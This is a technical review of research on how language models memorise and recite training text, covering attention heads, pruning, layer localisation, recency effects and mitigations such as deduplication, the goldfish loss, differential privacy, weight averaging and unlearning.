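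The weights that mattered may not be where the texts are stored. Most of these weights were in attention layers, although the memorised texts' alignment with their own updates was highest in the MLP layers. At step 2,000 the model had probably not seen most of the rare texts, so weights chosen at that point are more likely to be ones it uses to recite many different texts. The researchers selected the weights using the same 64 memorised texts on which they tested the intervention, so they have not shown that zeroing these weights would stop the model from reciting other texts.

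In models with up to 1 billion weights, disabling a single attention head had a similar effect. Without the first head of the first layer, Pythia 1B could complete only five of the 32 repeated texts and one of the 32 rare ones. Disabling this head also raised the loss on the controls by about 0.25, so it contributes to ordinary prediction too, and some of the drop in exact recitation may reflect this general damage. Disabling most of the other heads tested made little difference. The same search found no single head with such an effect in models with 1.4 billion weights or more.

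### How far the measurements can be trusted

The decomposition is exact only when every training step and the optimiser's full state are available, and Pythia's developers did not release the optimiser's state. The researchers therefore simulated one update at each of 33 checkpoints, using a batch into which they had inserted the tested texts. The results show what an exposure would have done at those points, not what the actual exposures did. The researchers also omitted momentum and estimated AdamW's rescaling from 256 other sequences. Omitting momentum may matter little for long-term forgetting because momentum fades quickly, but an error in the rescaling could change an update's direction and so distort the alignments.

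The sample is also small, with only 32 texts in each group, and results can vary widely within a group. The labels are imperfect too. Between 10% and 20% of the sequences on the published list of memorised text did not come out word for word when the researchers tested them, which they attribute to small numerical differences in hardware and software. Those texts are borderline cases more than errors, but they make the separation between the memorised groups and the controls less sharp than the design assumes.

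## What attention contributes to verbatim recall

Attention heads carry information from the words of the prompt to the position where the model predicts the next token. At each position, a head gives every available token j a score sⱼ and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

The head also computes a value vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token, and outputs the average of these vectors, weighted by a₁ to aₙ. If one of 50 tokens scores 2 and the rest score 0, that token gets 13% of the weight and the output is a blend of all 50 vectors. If it scores 8, it gets 98% and the output is almost exactly that token's vector. A head that concentrates its weight like this can supply a specific detail, such as a rare surname, that distinguishes one passage from others with similar wording.

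Theorists compare attention to an associative memory, which retrieves a stored item from an incomplete or noisy cue. In the analysis in *Attention over noisy examples* (2026), an attention layer retrieves as well from a large store as from a small one, whereas an older type of associative network gets worse as the store grows. But an attention head in a language model can only retrieve from the tokens in the prompt, so the rest of a memorized passage has to come from the model's weights.

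*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) proposes that attention heads identify which sequence the network is reading and pass this information to the MLP layer, which acts as a lookup table for what comes next. Small transformers failed to learn their training sequences when the researchers set the attention weights to zero throughout training.

### Removing heads from a trained model

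Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, tested how much recitation depends on attention in larger models. They drew on theoretical results showing that attention can memorise more examples as the number of heads grows. Earlier research had shown that many heads can be removed with little harm to performance.

One experiment added an on-off switch to every attention head of GPT-2-XL and of the deduplicated Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B. The switches were trained for 1,000 steps, with all other weights unchanged, to turn off as many heads as possible without raising the loss on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each model was then given the first 32 tokens of sequences it had memorised, and the experiment measured how often greedy decoding produced the next 32. For comparison, the experiment also removed the same number of heads at random, five times per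 model, and averaged the results.

| | GPT-2-XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads removed | 729 of 1,200 | 396 of 1,024 | 374 of 1,024 |
| Perplexity, full model | 10.08 | 7.56 | 6.90 |
| Perplexity, selected heads removed | 9.16 | 7.32 | 6.73 |
| Perplexity, random heads removed | 146.82 | 18.30 | 17.20 |
| Sequences reproduced, full model | 5,540 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Sequences reproduced, selected heads removed | 473 | 2,875 | 3,500 |
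| Sequences reproduced, random heads removed | 330 | 4,326 | 4,751 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower values mean better predictions. Removing random attention heads reduced recitation about as much as removing the selected ones, but it also ruined the models' predictions, and a model that predicts badly can't recite anything. Removing the selected heads is more informative, because the models could still predict Wikipedia text but could no longer recite most of the memorised sequences.

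Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro repeated the procedure with LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. This removed fewer heads, between 244 and 558 per model, and changed accuracy by at most about half a percentage point. The models still reproduced only 20% to 36% of the sequences. Since the two procedures selected different heads, the researchers concluded that memorisation is spread across the attention mechanism. (For GPT-2-XL they report identical recitation counts for random removal in both experiments, although one removed 729 heads and the other 558. One set of figures is probably a copying error.)

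The drop in recitation may overstate the underlying change. If errors on different tokens were independent, a model that ranked the correct token first 94% of the time would complete only about 14% of 32-token sequences, which is the result for Pythia 2.8B. Selection also adds to the drop, as it did in the OLMo study, where the model lost 18% of the sequences it had been able to recite after 5,000 steps of ordinary training. Removing attention heads had a much larger effect, so selection can explain only part of the drop.

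### Head pruning as a safeguard

Removing heads, or pruning, is attractive as a way to reduce leakage because it requires no retraining and the developer doesn't need to know which texts the model has memorised. But the evidence that it does little harm comes from the same two benchmarks that the researchers used to choose the heads. Although they tested on separate texts from each benchmark, switches trained on Wikipedia articles may just adapt the model to Wikipedia, which could also explain why perplexity improved. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge that the two benchmarks may not reflect abilities such as factual recall or reasoning over long documents.

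Pruning also leaves most of the model's weights unchanged, so other methods may still recover the text. After pruning on Wikipedia, GPT-2-XL still reproduced 6% of its sequences with 16-token prompts, 9% with 32-token prompts and 23% with 50-token prompts, even though the longer prompts required longer continuations. The Pythia models showed no such trend. The researchers used only greedy decoding and warn that random sampling, longer prompts or deliberate attacks might still extract the text.

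Anyone with the original weights can switch the attention heads back on. A developer could delete the heads before releasing a model, but Liu and colleagues recovered hidden book text from other models through further fine-tuning. Someone would need to test whether fine-tuning also restores recitation in a pruned model.

### Sharper attention on memorised text

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also investigated why pruning works. They counted how often an attention head put more than 95% of its weight on a single token, which they call saturation. This happened 1.40 times as often on memorised as on non-memorised sequences in Pythia 2.8B, and 1.76 times as often in GPT-2-XL. Pruning reduced these ratios to 1.22 and 1.32. Saturated heads were also more likely to focus on the same token on memorised text.

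The models also predicted memorised text with far more confidence, measured by the gap between the two highest logits. Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token, so a gap of g makes the top token e^g times as probable as the runner-up.

| | Average gap, full model | Average gap, pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, memorised | 8.79 | 3.60 |
| Pythia 2.8B, not memorised | 2.01 | 1.86 |
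| GPT-2-XL, memorised | 7.68 | 3.86 |
| GPT-2-XL, not memorised | 2.02 | 1.76 |

In Pythia 2.8B, pruning reduced the top token's typical lead on memorised text from about 6,600:1 to about 37:1. The smaller lead makes the model more likely to choose a wrong token somewhere in the sequence and stop reproducing the memorised text.

These measurements fit the idea that many heads jointly attend to the same cue, but Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro describe the evidence as correlational. Saturation, agreement and confidence all fall when heads are removed, but this doesn't show that one causes another. The comparison texts were not matched for predictability, so some of the difference may reflect how easy the memorised texts are to predict. The saturation count also includes heads that favour an uninformative token. Heads in many language models put most of their weight on the first token when there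 is nothing useful to retrieve, and this would count as both saturation and agreement.

In *AttenMIA*, Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) used attention patterns to tell training texts from unseen ones. They found that the attention of OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, was slightly more concentrated when it processed training texts, particularly in the later layers. They then trained a classifier on labelled texts of both kinds, using features such as how much a head's attention pattern changes from one layer to the next and how much it shifts when some tokens are dropped or replaced. On 32-token texts from a benchmark called WikiMIA, the classifier identified 87.9% of Llama 13B's training texts with a false-positive rate of 1%. The best earlier method in the comparison identified 13.3%.

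This result probably overstates what attention reveals about training. The unseen texts in WikiMIA come from newer Wikipedia articles, so a classifier can learn to recognise recent topics instead of unfamiliar text. A second benchmark, MIMIR, takes both its training texts and its unseen texts from the Pile. On MIMIR, a random training text scored above a random unseen one about 73% of the time for Wikipedia and 66% to 71% of the time for general web pages. The figure was 99% or more for code and automatically generated mathematics problems, which suggests that the two groups still differ in other ways. Running the classifier on a model trained on neither group would show how much of its success comes from such differences.

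Even a perfect detector of this kind would show only that the model has seen a text, not that it can recite it.

### A head that attends to rare words

Other researchers have tried to find the parts of a model responsible for recitation. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small model with 12 layers of 12 heads. It could recite 442 of 13,450 test passages, completing 50 tokens from a 50-token prompt. The researchers computed how strongly the loss on each passage would respond to a small change in each weight. For memorised passages, the response was stronger in the lower layers than it was for other passages. One head in the second layer stood out. (They number the layers from zero and call it head 2 in layer 1.)

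This head attends mainly to rare words. The researchers ranked the tokens of each prompt by how common they were in the dataset and found a correlation of −0.97 between rank and the attention the head gave, with rarer tokens receiving more. In a newsletter sign-up notice, it favoured words such as "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email". Changing one such word can disrupt recitation. When the researchers replaced "email", about 20 tokens before the end of a prompt, the model reproduced 45 fewer tokens of the passage. They suggest that the model may identify a passage by its rare words and use them as a key to look up the continuation.

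The head attended more to rare words across the test passages in general, including the many that the model had not memorised, so it may be a general-purpose head on which recitation happens to depend. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* similarly found that disabling one head in Pythia 1B harmed ordinary prediction as well as recitation. Stoehr and colleagues also found that memorisation involves many other components, and different components appeared important when they copied internal activations from one prompt to another.

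Fine-tuning only the 0.1% of weights with the strongest response suppressed memorised passages, while fine-tuning a random 0.1% did not. But Huang and colleagues showed that this does not erase the text. They applied the method, and a similar one that adjusts all weights, to the same small model, then tried about a thousand altered versions of each prompt. The share of passages they could extract in full rose from 22% with the original prompt to 56% with the altered versions.

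Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, suggest that a small group of components starts verbatim recitation, while the text itself is stored throughout the model. They searched GPT-Neo 125M for connections between components that affect whether it begins to recite a Wikipedia passage. A set of 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, accounted for most of the effect. Disrupting them also usually stopped recitation that had already begun, reducing how often the model ranked the memorised token first from 97% of cases to 12%. A set of 14 connections could control whether the model continued to recite, but could not reliably control whether it started.

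These results depended on pairs of similar prompts the researchers constructed. When they replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of activations from the paired prompt, the selected connections no longer had the expected effect. Many of the passages were also one-line biographies with a fixed format, which a model can partly complete without memorising them.

### Lower layers or deeper ones?

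Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, reached a different conclusion about where memorisation occurs. They studied six GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion weights, using 15,000 memorised passages for each family. They bypassed attention in one block at a time by making every position attend only to itself, and left the MLP layers in place.

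Bypassing attention in one of the last blocks often reduced recitation considerably, with little effect on standard benchmarks. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, this was true of blocks in the last quarter of the model. Bypassing it in an early block usually left the model unable to produce coherent text. Single blocks mattered less in larger models, but bypassing attention in a quarter of the blocks at once reduced exact recitation almost to zero in every model. The researchers concluded that the deeper attention layers are mainly responsible for memorisation.

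Recitation nearly disappeared whichever quarter of the attention layers the researchers bypassed, so it depends on attention at every depth. The last quarter differs mainly in that bypassing it does less damage to the model's other abilities. Some of the contrast between recitation and those abilities may come from the tests, because exact matching is more sensitive to small changes than a multiple-choice benchmark. The researchers' mathematical analysis also suggests that a disturbance in an early layer can grow as it passes through later ones, whether or not the early layer had anything to do with memorisation.

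Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026), in *Guess or Recall?*, offer a way to reconcile the findings. They fed the attention weights of three Pythia models to image-recognition networks and tested 54 ways of dividing sequences into groups. If the networks could tell the groups apart, they took this as a sign that the groups involved different attention patterns.

The best scheme had three groups: sequences the model had not memorised, memorised sequences whose ending was largely predictable from the prompt, and all other memorised sequences, labelled "recalled". On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, the lowest score for any group was 89.0%, compared with 64.7% for Prashanth and colleagues' scheme, which separates rarely repeated sequences from often repeated ones. Four groups are harder to classify than three, but the new scheme still scored well above the best four-group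 scheme after an adjustment for chance.

The classifiers often failed to distinguish rarely repeated memorised sequences from other groups, so Dentan and colleagues found no distinct attention mechanism for them. They conclude that such sequences are either guessed or recalled in the same way as frequently repeated text. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that most apparent cases of memorisation from one exposure are templates or variants of other texts. But the classifiers used only attention weights, combined across all heads in each layer, so recall of rarely and frequently repeated text could still differ in individual heads, value vectors or MLP layers.

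The most informative attention patterns were in the lower layers for guessed sequences, where they linked repeated parts of the text, and in the highest layers for recalled sequences, where they linked each token to the few before it. Dentan and colleagues note that 54% of Stoehr and colleagues' passages were code, which is often easy to guess from its syntax. They suggest that Stoehr and colleagues mainly saw guessing in the lower layers, while Menta and colleagues saw recall in the upper ones.

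Another experiment by Huang and colleagues makes it unlikely that this is the whole explanation. They continued training two copies of Pythia 160M on the same data, but added a set of passages to the data for one copy. They then transferred internal activations from that copy to the other, excluding tokens that the other copy could already predict. In most layers, more than half of the transfers that produced the next memorised token still did so when the layer's attention or MLP weights came from the copy trained without the passages. The proportion was only about 30% for attention in layers 1 and 4 and for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3, so these components, all in the lower half of the model, probably hold information specific to the passages.

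The studies also measured different things:

| Study | Models | Measurement | Layers it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoehr and colleagues | GPT-Neo 125M | How strongly the loss responds to each weight | Lower |
| Huang and colleagues | Pythia 160M | Transfer of activations between models | Lower |
| Menta and colleagues | GPT-Neo and Pythia, 1.3B to 12B | Effect of bypassing attention | Upper, because bypassing them costs least |
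| Dentan and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B to 12B | Attention patterns that distinguish groups of text | Lower for guessed text, upper for recalled text |
| Zaree and colleagues | Pythia 1.4B | Attention patterns on training and unseen texts | All |

The two studies that point only to lower layers used the smallest models, so size could explain some of the disagreement. The layers may also have different roles, with lower layers identifying the passage and upper layers making the model confident enough to reproduce it exactly. Lasy and colleagues cite earlier work that found early layers promote the memorised token and upper layers increase confidence in it. Bypassing attention separately for guessed and recalled texts, in models of several sizes, would test these explanations against each other.

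### Memorising with frozen attention

An attention head can be necessary for reciting a text even if it stores nothing about that text. To find out which weights must change for a model to memorise a passage, Huang and colleagues continued training Pythia 160M from step 80,000 with new passages inserted at regular intervals. They trained all the weights in one version, only the MLP layers in another, and only the attention heads in a third.

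When a passage appeared in one of every 10,000 training examples, the model with frozen attention heads memorised about 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as the fully trainable model. It could recite the new passages using heads trained only on other text. Huang and colleagues conclude that verbatim memorisation requires changes to the MLP layers, but that the model can largely reuse its existing attention mechanisms if the text is frequent enough.

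When a passage appeared in one of every 50,000 examples, neither the MLP layers nor the attention heads were enough by themselves for verbatim recall. Even that rate is very high for ordinary pretraining, since the passage would appear about 2,900 times in a full Pythia run. The experiment therefore doesn't show that attention weights are unimportant for a private letter that appears once or twice. The comparison is also uneven, because the MLP layers contain 35% of this model's weights and the attention heads only 17%.

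Attention heads' behaviour can still change when their weights are frozen. As the MLP layers change, they alter the input to heads in later blocks, which may then attend to different tokens. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's pruning results, which showed that models need many of their heads to recite text, are compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that those heads need not have changed for the model to store it.

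### Does attention explain the recency effect?

The idea that attention makes late-seen text more exposed is a hypothesis. None of these studies compared texts by training position, and a search of arXiv found no study that compares attention on text seen early and late in pretraining.

One way attention could have such an effect is by becoming better at picking out useful cues as training proceeds, so that later exposures leave more usable memories. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) provides some indirect support. Small models trained to recall associations between tokens gained this ability as they learned to concentrate their attention on the relevant tokens, and repetition in the data made both happen sooner. But in Pythia, Lesci and colleagues found that the immediate gain from an exposure was largest early in training, the opposite of what this explanation would predict for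 loss. The explanation might still hold for extraction, since Huang and colleagues found that later checkpoints memorised longer stretches of text.

The other possibility is that the attention weights store details of recent texts until later training overwrites them. This would produce a recency effect, but so would overwriting in the MLP layers. Weight decay and interference from other data affect both kinds of weights. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found traces of recency in activations, but attention and MLP layers both contribute to those activations, so the traces could come from either or both. Biderman and colleagues suggest that what a model memorises at a given stage depends on its remaining capacity, its command of language and the other data competing for that capacity, none of which is specific to attention.

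Testing whether attention contributes to the recency effect requires changing the attention weights and measuring whether the effect changes too. Comparing attention on early and late texts is not enough, because if a model remembers late texts better for any reason, its attention on them will probably look more like its attention on other memorised text.

Researchers could extend Huang and colleagues' frozen-attention experiment to test whether better recall of late passages depends on changes to the attention weights. They could continue training from a single checkpoint at a constant learning rate, inserting the same randomly chosen passages early in one run and late in another, then repeat both runs with the attention weights frozen. Suppose that, when all weights are trainable, the final log-probability of the passages is 0.10 per token higher if they are inserted late. If the difference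 is still 0.09 with frozen attention, most of it does not require changes to the attention weights. If the difference disappears, it probably does require them, provided that the frozen model still memorises the passages at first.

Researchers could also copy the late model's attention weights into the early model. If the early model then recalls the passages much better, those weights carry at least part of the recency advantage. Doing the reverse, and repeating the test with the MLP weights, would show whether the result is specific to attention. The separate effects might not sum to the full advantage, because the attention and MLP weights were trained together. Researchers would also have to check the loss on ordinary text, since mismatched weights could damage recall by making the model worse in general.

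The pruning experiment could provide a first check that takes less compute than the training experiments, because the order of Pythia's training data is public. Researchers could group the memorised sequences by when the model last saw them, match the groups for number of copies and initial confidence, and compare how many sequences in each group the model can still reproduce after heads are removed. If the model lost more of the late sequences, that would suggest that recalling them depends more on those heads, but only the training experiments could show whether attention makes late sequences more exposed.

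## Ways to reduce leakage and what they cost

Developers can act on the recency effect without knowing whether attention, weight decay or interference causes it. They have options at every stage, from preparing the data to checking the finished model's answers:

| Measure | What it changes | Relation to training position |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | When the model sees a text | Uses the effect directly |
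| Deduplication | How many copies the model sees | Mostly independent, but removes late copies |
| Goldfish loss | Which tokens the model learns to predict | Independent |
| Placement within the context window | What precedes the text in its training sequence | Independent |
| Differential privacy | How much one piece of data can affect the model | Same limit at every position |
| Interpolation | How much of the latest training the weights keep | Removes mainly what came last |
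| Unlearning | What the model retains of chosen texts | Independent |
| Output filter | What the user receives | Independent |

Only differential privacy gives a guarantee. The evidence for the other measures is that particular tests recovered less text than before.

### Ordering, and where to put a collection of books

Wei et al. and Lesci et al. advise developers to put sensitive text early in training, while Leybzon and Kervadec tentatively prefer the middle. The evidence for early placement is much stronger because Wei et al. controlled when the model saw each text, which Leybzon and Kervadec did not know.

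Moving text to another point in training takes almost no computation, but when a text is placed where the finished model retains little of it, the model also tends to learn little from it. This is why developers save their most valued data for late in the run. In experiments by Bergsma and colleagues, code helped most in the tenth of the run that the model retained best. A mathematics-rich mixture placed at the predicted best point of an original pretraining run, about 97% of the way through, worked as well as it did in the best of their continued-training runs. They also cite another team's experiment in which selected data worked best when it filled the last 40% of training.

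Suppose a developer licenses 10,000 books, about a billion tokens, for a training run of a trillion tokens. The licence allows training but forbids the model to output long passages. The formula from Bergsma and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the effect of placing the books at each position in the run. The table uses a learning rate that falls linearly to zero, a timescale τ of 0.1 and a drift exponent m of 2. It also includes a hypothetical passage whose loss per token would fall from 2.5 to 0.1 at the best position, and by proportionally less elsewhere.

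| Position of the books | Retention relative to the best position | Loss on the passage | Probability of a 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the run | 0.1% | 2.50 | 10⁻⁵⁴ |
| 50% | 36% | 1.64 | 10⁻³⁶ |
| 85% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| 95% | 76% | 0.68 | 10⁻¹⁵ |

Placing the books at the start of the run keeps them safe from extraction, but the model gains little from them. If they are placed in the middle, about a third of the retention remains, yet nobody could extract the passage by sampling. The suffix probability falls exponentially as the loss rises, while the benefit to general ability probably shrinks more gradually. The middle may therefore be a reasonable compromise between learning and exposure, although the beginning is safer.

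The example depends on a formula for average loss, but a model may retain a few passages far better than average. A developer could check this by holding back some of the books, training small models that see the rest at different points in training, and measuring both the loss on the held-back books and the share of passages from the other books that a prefix test extracts.

Developers could also train on the original books early and reworded versions late, if the licence allows it. Wei and colleagues trained models on many paraphrases of each invented biography instead of exact copies, and the models could still supply the personal details. At high copy counts, the 8-billion-parameter model did better after paraphrases than after exact copies when the prompt gave only a name. Rewording may therefore preserve what a model learns from a book while making its exact sentences harder to extract.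 It would not protect a medical record, because the facts themselves are sensitive.

### Deduplication

Deduplication removes repeated passages and near-identical documents before training. Xiong and colleagues report an earlier study in which models trained on the original data generated ten times as many memorised tokens as models trained on deduplicated data. Another study they review found that memorisation rises more than proportionally with the number of copies, so removing most copies of a common text should reduce its exposure by an even larger factor.

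The main drawback of deduplication is the computation needed to search the corpus. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) note that in earlier work, models trained on deduplicated data did as well as others on standard tasks. Deduplication is therefore an easy first step. Keeping sensitive text away from the end of training also depends on it, because even one missed copy may fall there.

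Deduplication leaves in the repeated text that its search misses, such as reworded copies and passages shared by otherwise different documents. Developers also reintroduce repetition when they train on a dataset twice or repeat favoured sources in the cooldown. The combined attacks by More and colleagues still worked on models trained on deduplicated data.

Wei and colleagues recommend both deduplicating the data and diluting it in a larger corpus. Dilution may work less well in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights. Bergsma and colleagues found that adding experts to small mixture-of-experts models deepened the dip in the re-evaluation curve, a sign of stronger memorisation. Each expert trains on only a fraction of the tokens, so the model behaves as if it had trained on less data for its size.

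### The goldfish loss

A developer can also change what the model learns from each copy. The goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the training loss:

loss = −(1/|G|) × sum of Gᵢ × log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens not skipped. Skipped tokens still serve as context for later ones, but the model isn't directly trained to predict them. To reproduce the passage, it has to predict each skipped token from what it learned from other text, and a wrong prediction can make the rest of the output diverge from the passage.

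The method must skip the same tokens in every copy of a passage, or the model would learn the whole passage from the copies combined. It therefore decides whether to skip each token using a number, called a hash, computed from the tokens before it. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) tested the idea on a few texts repeated many times and in more ordinary training.

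The developers of the Apertus models skipped 2% of tokens, choosing each by a hash of the 50 tokens up to that point. At this rate, a 50-token suffix has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of containing no skipped token, while a 500-token suffix almost always contains several. The method should therefore interrupt long recitations more reliably than short ones.

To test the goldfish loss, the developers trained Llama-style models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights on 83 billion tokens, using either that loss or the ordinary one. *Apertus* reports that the goldfish loss kept recitation low at every size, though recitation of the most repeated texts rose slightly in the largest model.

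The Apertus models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, were trained on passages from Project Gutenberg books repeated up to 128 times. The developers gave them prefixes of 50 to 5,000 tokens and compared the next 500 tokens with the original using Rouge-L, which measures how much of the original reappears in the same order, with or without gaps. The scores stayed around 0.18, the level for unrelated books. Greedy decoding often produced repetitive loops, which could have artificially lowered the scores, but random sampling gave similar scores.

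This effect is surprisingly large. For passages seen 128 times, the 70-billion-weight model's longest unbroken match averaged only six or seven tokens. Skipped tokens are about 50 apart on average, so a model that recited a passage up to the first skipped token would usually produce a much longer match. Other factors probably helped. Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens, which diluted the inserted passages, and the insertions stopped at 12 trillion, so the model had 3 trillion more tokens of training in which to forget them. Apertus was not also trained with the ordinary loss for comparison, so the smaller paired models are better evidence that the goldfish loss itself works. Tests on the inserted passages also don't measure how well it protects text seen in the cooldown.

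The goldfish loss did little measured harm to model performance. On Wikipedia text, the loss raised perplexity from 18.71 to 18.96 in the smallest of the paired models and lowered it from 13.15 to 12.44 in the largest. Benchmark scores also rose in some cases and fell in others.

The method's main weakness is near-duplicates. If one copy of a poem has a line break that another lacks, the hashes differ for the next 50 tokens, so the model skips different tokens in each copy and can learn every token. Among 10,672 test passages, 22 had Rouge-L scores of 0.7 or more, and all came from widely copied works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. A copyrighted bestseller that circulates in many slightly different files could still be memorized, so the training data needs good deduplication beforehand.

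### Moving text deeper into the context window

A text's position within its training sequence also affects recitation, regardless of when in the run the sequence appears. Xu and colleagues trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights on 83 billion tokens, 2% of which came from Project Gutenberg. Each book excerpt filled a whole sequence of 8,192 tokens and appeared between 1 and 128 times, with 500 excerpts at each of several frequencies.

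When given only the first 50 tokens of excerpts it had seen 128 times, the 8-billion-parameter model could reproduce 8,000 tokens without an error for almost half of them. It reproduced far less when the prompt came from slightly later in the excerpt. Xu and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on the first tokens of the context window to retrieve memorised text. Hiding the special marker at the start of each document did not remove the effect, so the opening text itself must serve as a cue.

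They then tried to use this as a safeguard. They replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each sequence with random excerpts from other books, so that the text to be protected always came later. For text that the 8-billion-weight model saw 128 times, the results with 500-token prefixes were:

| | Text at the start of the window | Text 4,000 tokens in |
|---|---|---|
| Rouge-L of the output | 0.965 | 0.181 |
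| Longest unbroken match, as a share of the suffix | 95.1% | 1.1% |
| Perplexity on the correct suffix | 1.01 | 3.64 |

The outputs were no closer to the original than unrelated text would be, and longer prefixes did not help. But the model had clearly learned something about the text, since its perplexity on the suffixes fell from 82 for text seen once to 3.64 for text seen 128 times. The protection therefore limits recall more than storage, and a different prompt might get around it. In training, the protected text always followed 4,000 tokens of other text, whereas the main tests put it at the start of the prompt. An attacker could recreate the training position by adding 4,000 tokens of filler. The measure is hard to rely on until someone tests this attack.

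Rearranging the training text may also weaken the model. Xu and colleagues found no loss on standard benchmarks, but the rearranged model was much worse at predicting books from the start of a prompt, at least when it had seen them only once. Its perplexity on text seen once was 82, compared with 16 in ordinary training. Some other text also has to fill the start of each sequence, where it is exposed to extraction.

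von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, confirm part of the finding. In their models with 3 billion weights, prompts from the start of an excerpt recovered significantly more text than prompts from random places.

One study mainly tested whether rearranging text within a sequence changes memorisation. Fill-in-the-middle training moves a middle section of each document to the end, so that the model learns to complete it from the text on both sides. In a strict test that counted only exact 32-token continuations, this reduced the number of extractable passages from 3,279 to 2,230. But for text repeated 128 times, more passages were extractable than after ordinary training. A developer who adopted the method for privacy could therefore increase the exposure of the most repeated texts.

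Changing the batch size may also reduce leakage. Xu and colleagues found that models recited frequently repeated books less when trained with batches of 0.5 million tokens than with batches of 2 million. Huang and colleagues had found the opposite for a passage inserted once, because a single text has more influence on a small batch. The results need not conflict. Xu and colleagues kept the total amount of data fixed, so smaller batches meant more updates, which may have overwritten more of what the model learned from one copy before it saw the next.

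### Differentially private pretraining

Differential privacy limits how much any single piece of training data can affect the finished model. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit of data, and for every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

The probabilities come from the randomness in training. The smaller ε and δ are, the less the outcome can depend on the unit. The limit also covers anything an attacker does with the model afterwards, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

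Differentially private training computes the gradient for each protected unit of data separately, shrinks any gradient above a fixed length, and adds random noise to the sum before updating the weights. The usual analysis assumes that the attacker sees the model after every update, so releasing many checkpoints does not weaken the guarantee. The guarantee is also the same for data seen early and late in training.

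In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-weight model pretrained with differential privacy. Its guarantee covers individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, with ε at most 2 and δ about 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose a model that never saw a sequence would produce a particular 50-token suffix from it with probability 10⁻²⁰. Training on the sequence can raise that probability to at most e² × 10⁻²⁰ + 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in ten billion, averaged over possible training runs.

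The choice of unit matters a great deal, because the guarantee weakens quickly when the same text occurs in several sequences. For k sequences, ε becomes kε and δ grows by a factor of (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). With the figures above, the upper limit on the suffix's probability is then:

| Sequences containing the text | Upper limit on the suffix's probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
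| 10 | 0.8% |
| 13 | No limit |

The true probability may be far below the limit, but a person whose address appears on 13 web pages has no formal protection. Developers could choose a larger unit, such as everything about one person, but they would need to find all of that person's data and usually add more noise.

The noise makes training much less efficient. In Google's tests, VaultGemma performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Google detected no memorisation when it prompted the model with 50-token prefixes from its training data, but most developers would not accept a general-purpose model that is five years behind.

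Less noise might offer a better compromise. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (2025) describes pretraining models of several sizes, similar in design to Google's Gemma 2, on educational web pages with different amounts of noise. Small amounts reduced extraction effectively but gave weaker guarantees than standard differential privacy. Those guarantees may be too weak to rule out extraction, so a developer would be relying mainly on the observed reduction.

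### Averaging a model with its earlier self

Once training is over, a developer can move the weights part of the way back towards an earlier version of the model:

new weights = (1 − α) × earlier weights + α × final weights

*Cheap Forgetting* tests this on a one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, fine-tuned on text containing 100 planted 16-digit numbers. The fine-tuned model could reproduce 97% of the numbers, while the model at the midpoint (α = 0.5) reproduced none. With only 100 numbers, the true reproduction rate at the midpoint could be as high as about 3% for numbers of this kind.

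Averaging also reduced leakage much more than ending the fine-tuning early. When the two models predicted unseen text equally well, the averaged model reproduced 7% of the numbers, while the model stopped early reproduced 71%.

Fine-tuning raised the loss on unseen text from 2.20 to 2.39, and averaging brought it back to 2.20. This doesn't show that averaging preserves the benefits of fine-tuning, because fine-tuning had made the model worse by this measure. A developer normally fine-tunes a model to teach it something useful, and would need to check how much of that remains after averaging.

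In principle, the same method could reduce the exposure of late pretraining data. A developer could average the final model with a checkpoint from just before the cooldown. This would weaken memorization of the newest data most, but it would also weaken much of what the model was meant to learn during the cooldown. The earlier checkpoint must not have been trained on the sensitive text. Results for merged models in *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* suggest that averaging models that have all been trained on the text may increase leakage.

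### Unlearning

Unlearning methods train or edit a finished model to remove chosen texts while keeping its other abilities. Ideally, the result would match a model that never saw those texts. Researchers rarely have such a model for comparison, but Hubble's standard models serve this purpose.

Wei and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on their 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. They took passages from obscure books and invented biographies that the model had seen 256 times, tried to remove half of them, and checked whether the model kept the other half. No method succeeded, since all three weakened the texts they targeted but also damaged the similar texts that were meant to stay. When the researchers added the second half to the data the methods were set to preserve, the results were much the same, though two of the methods did worse.

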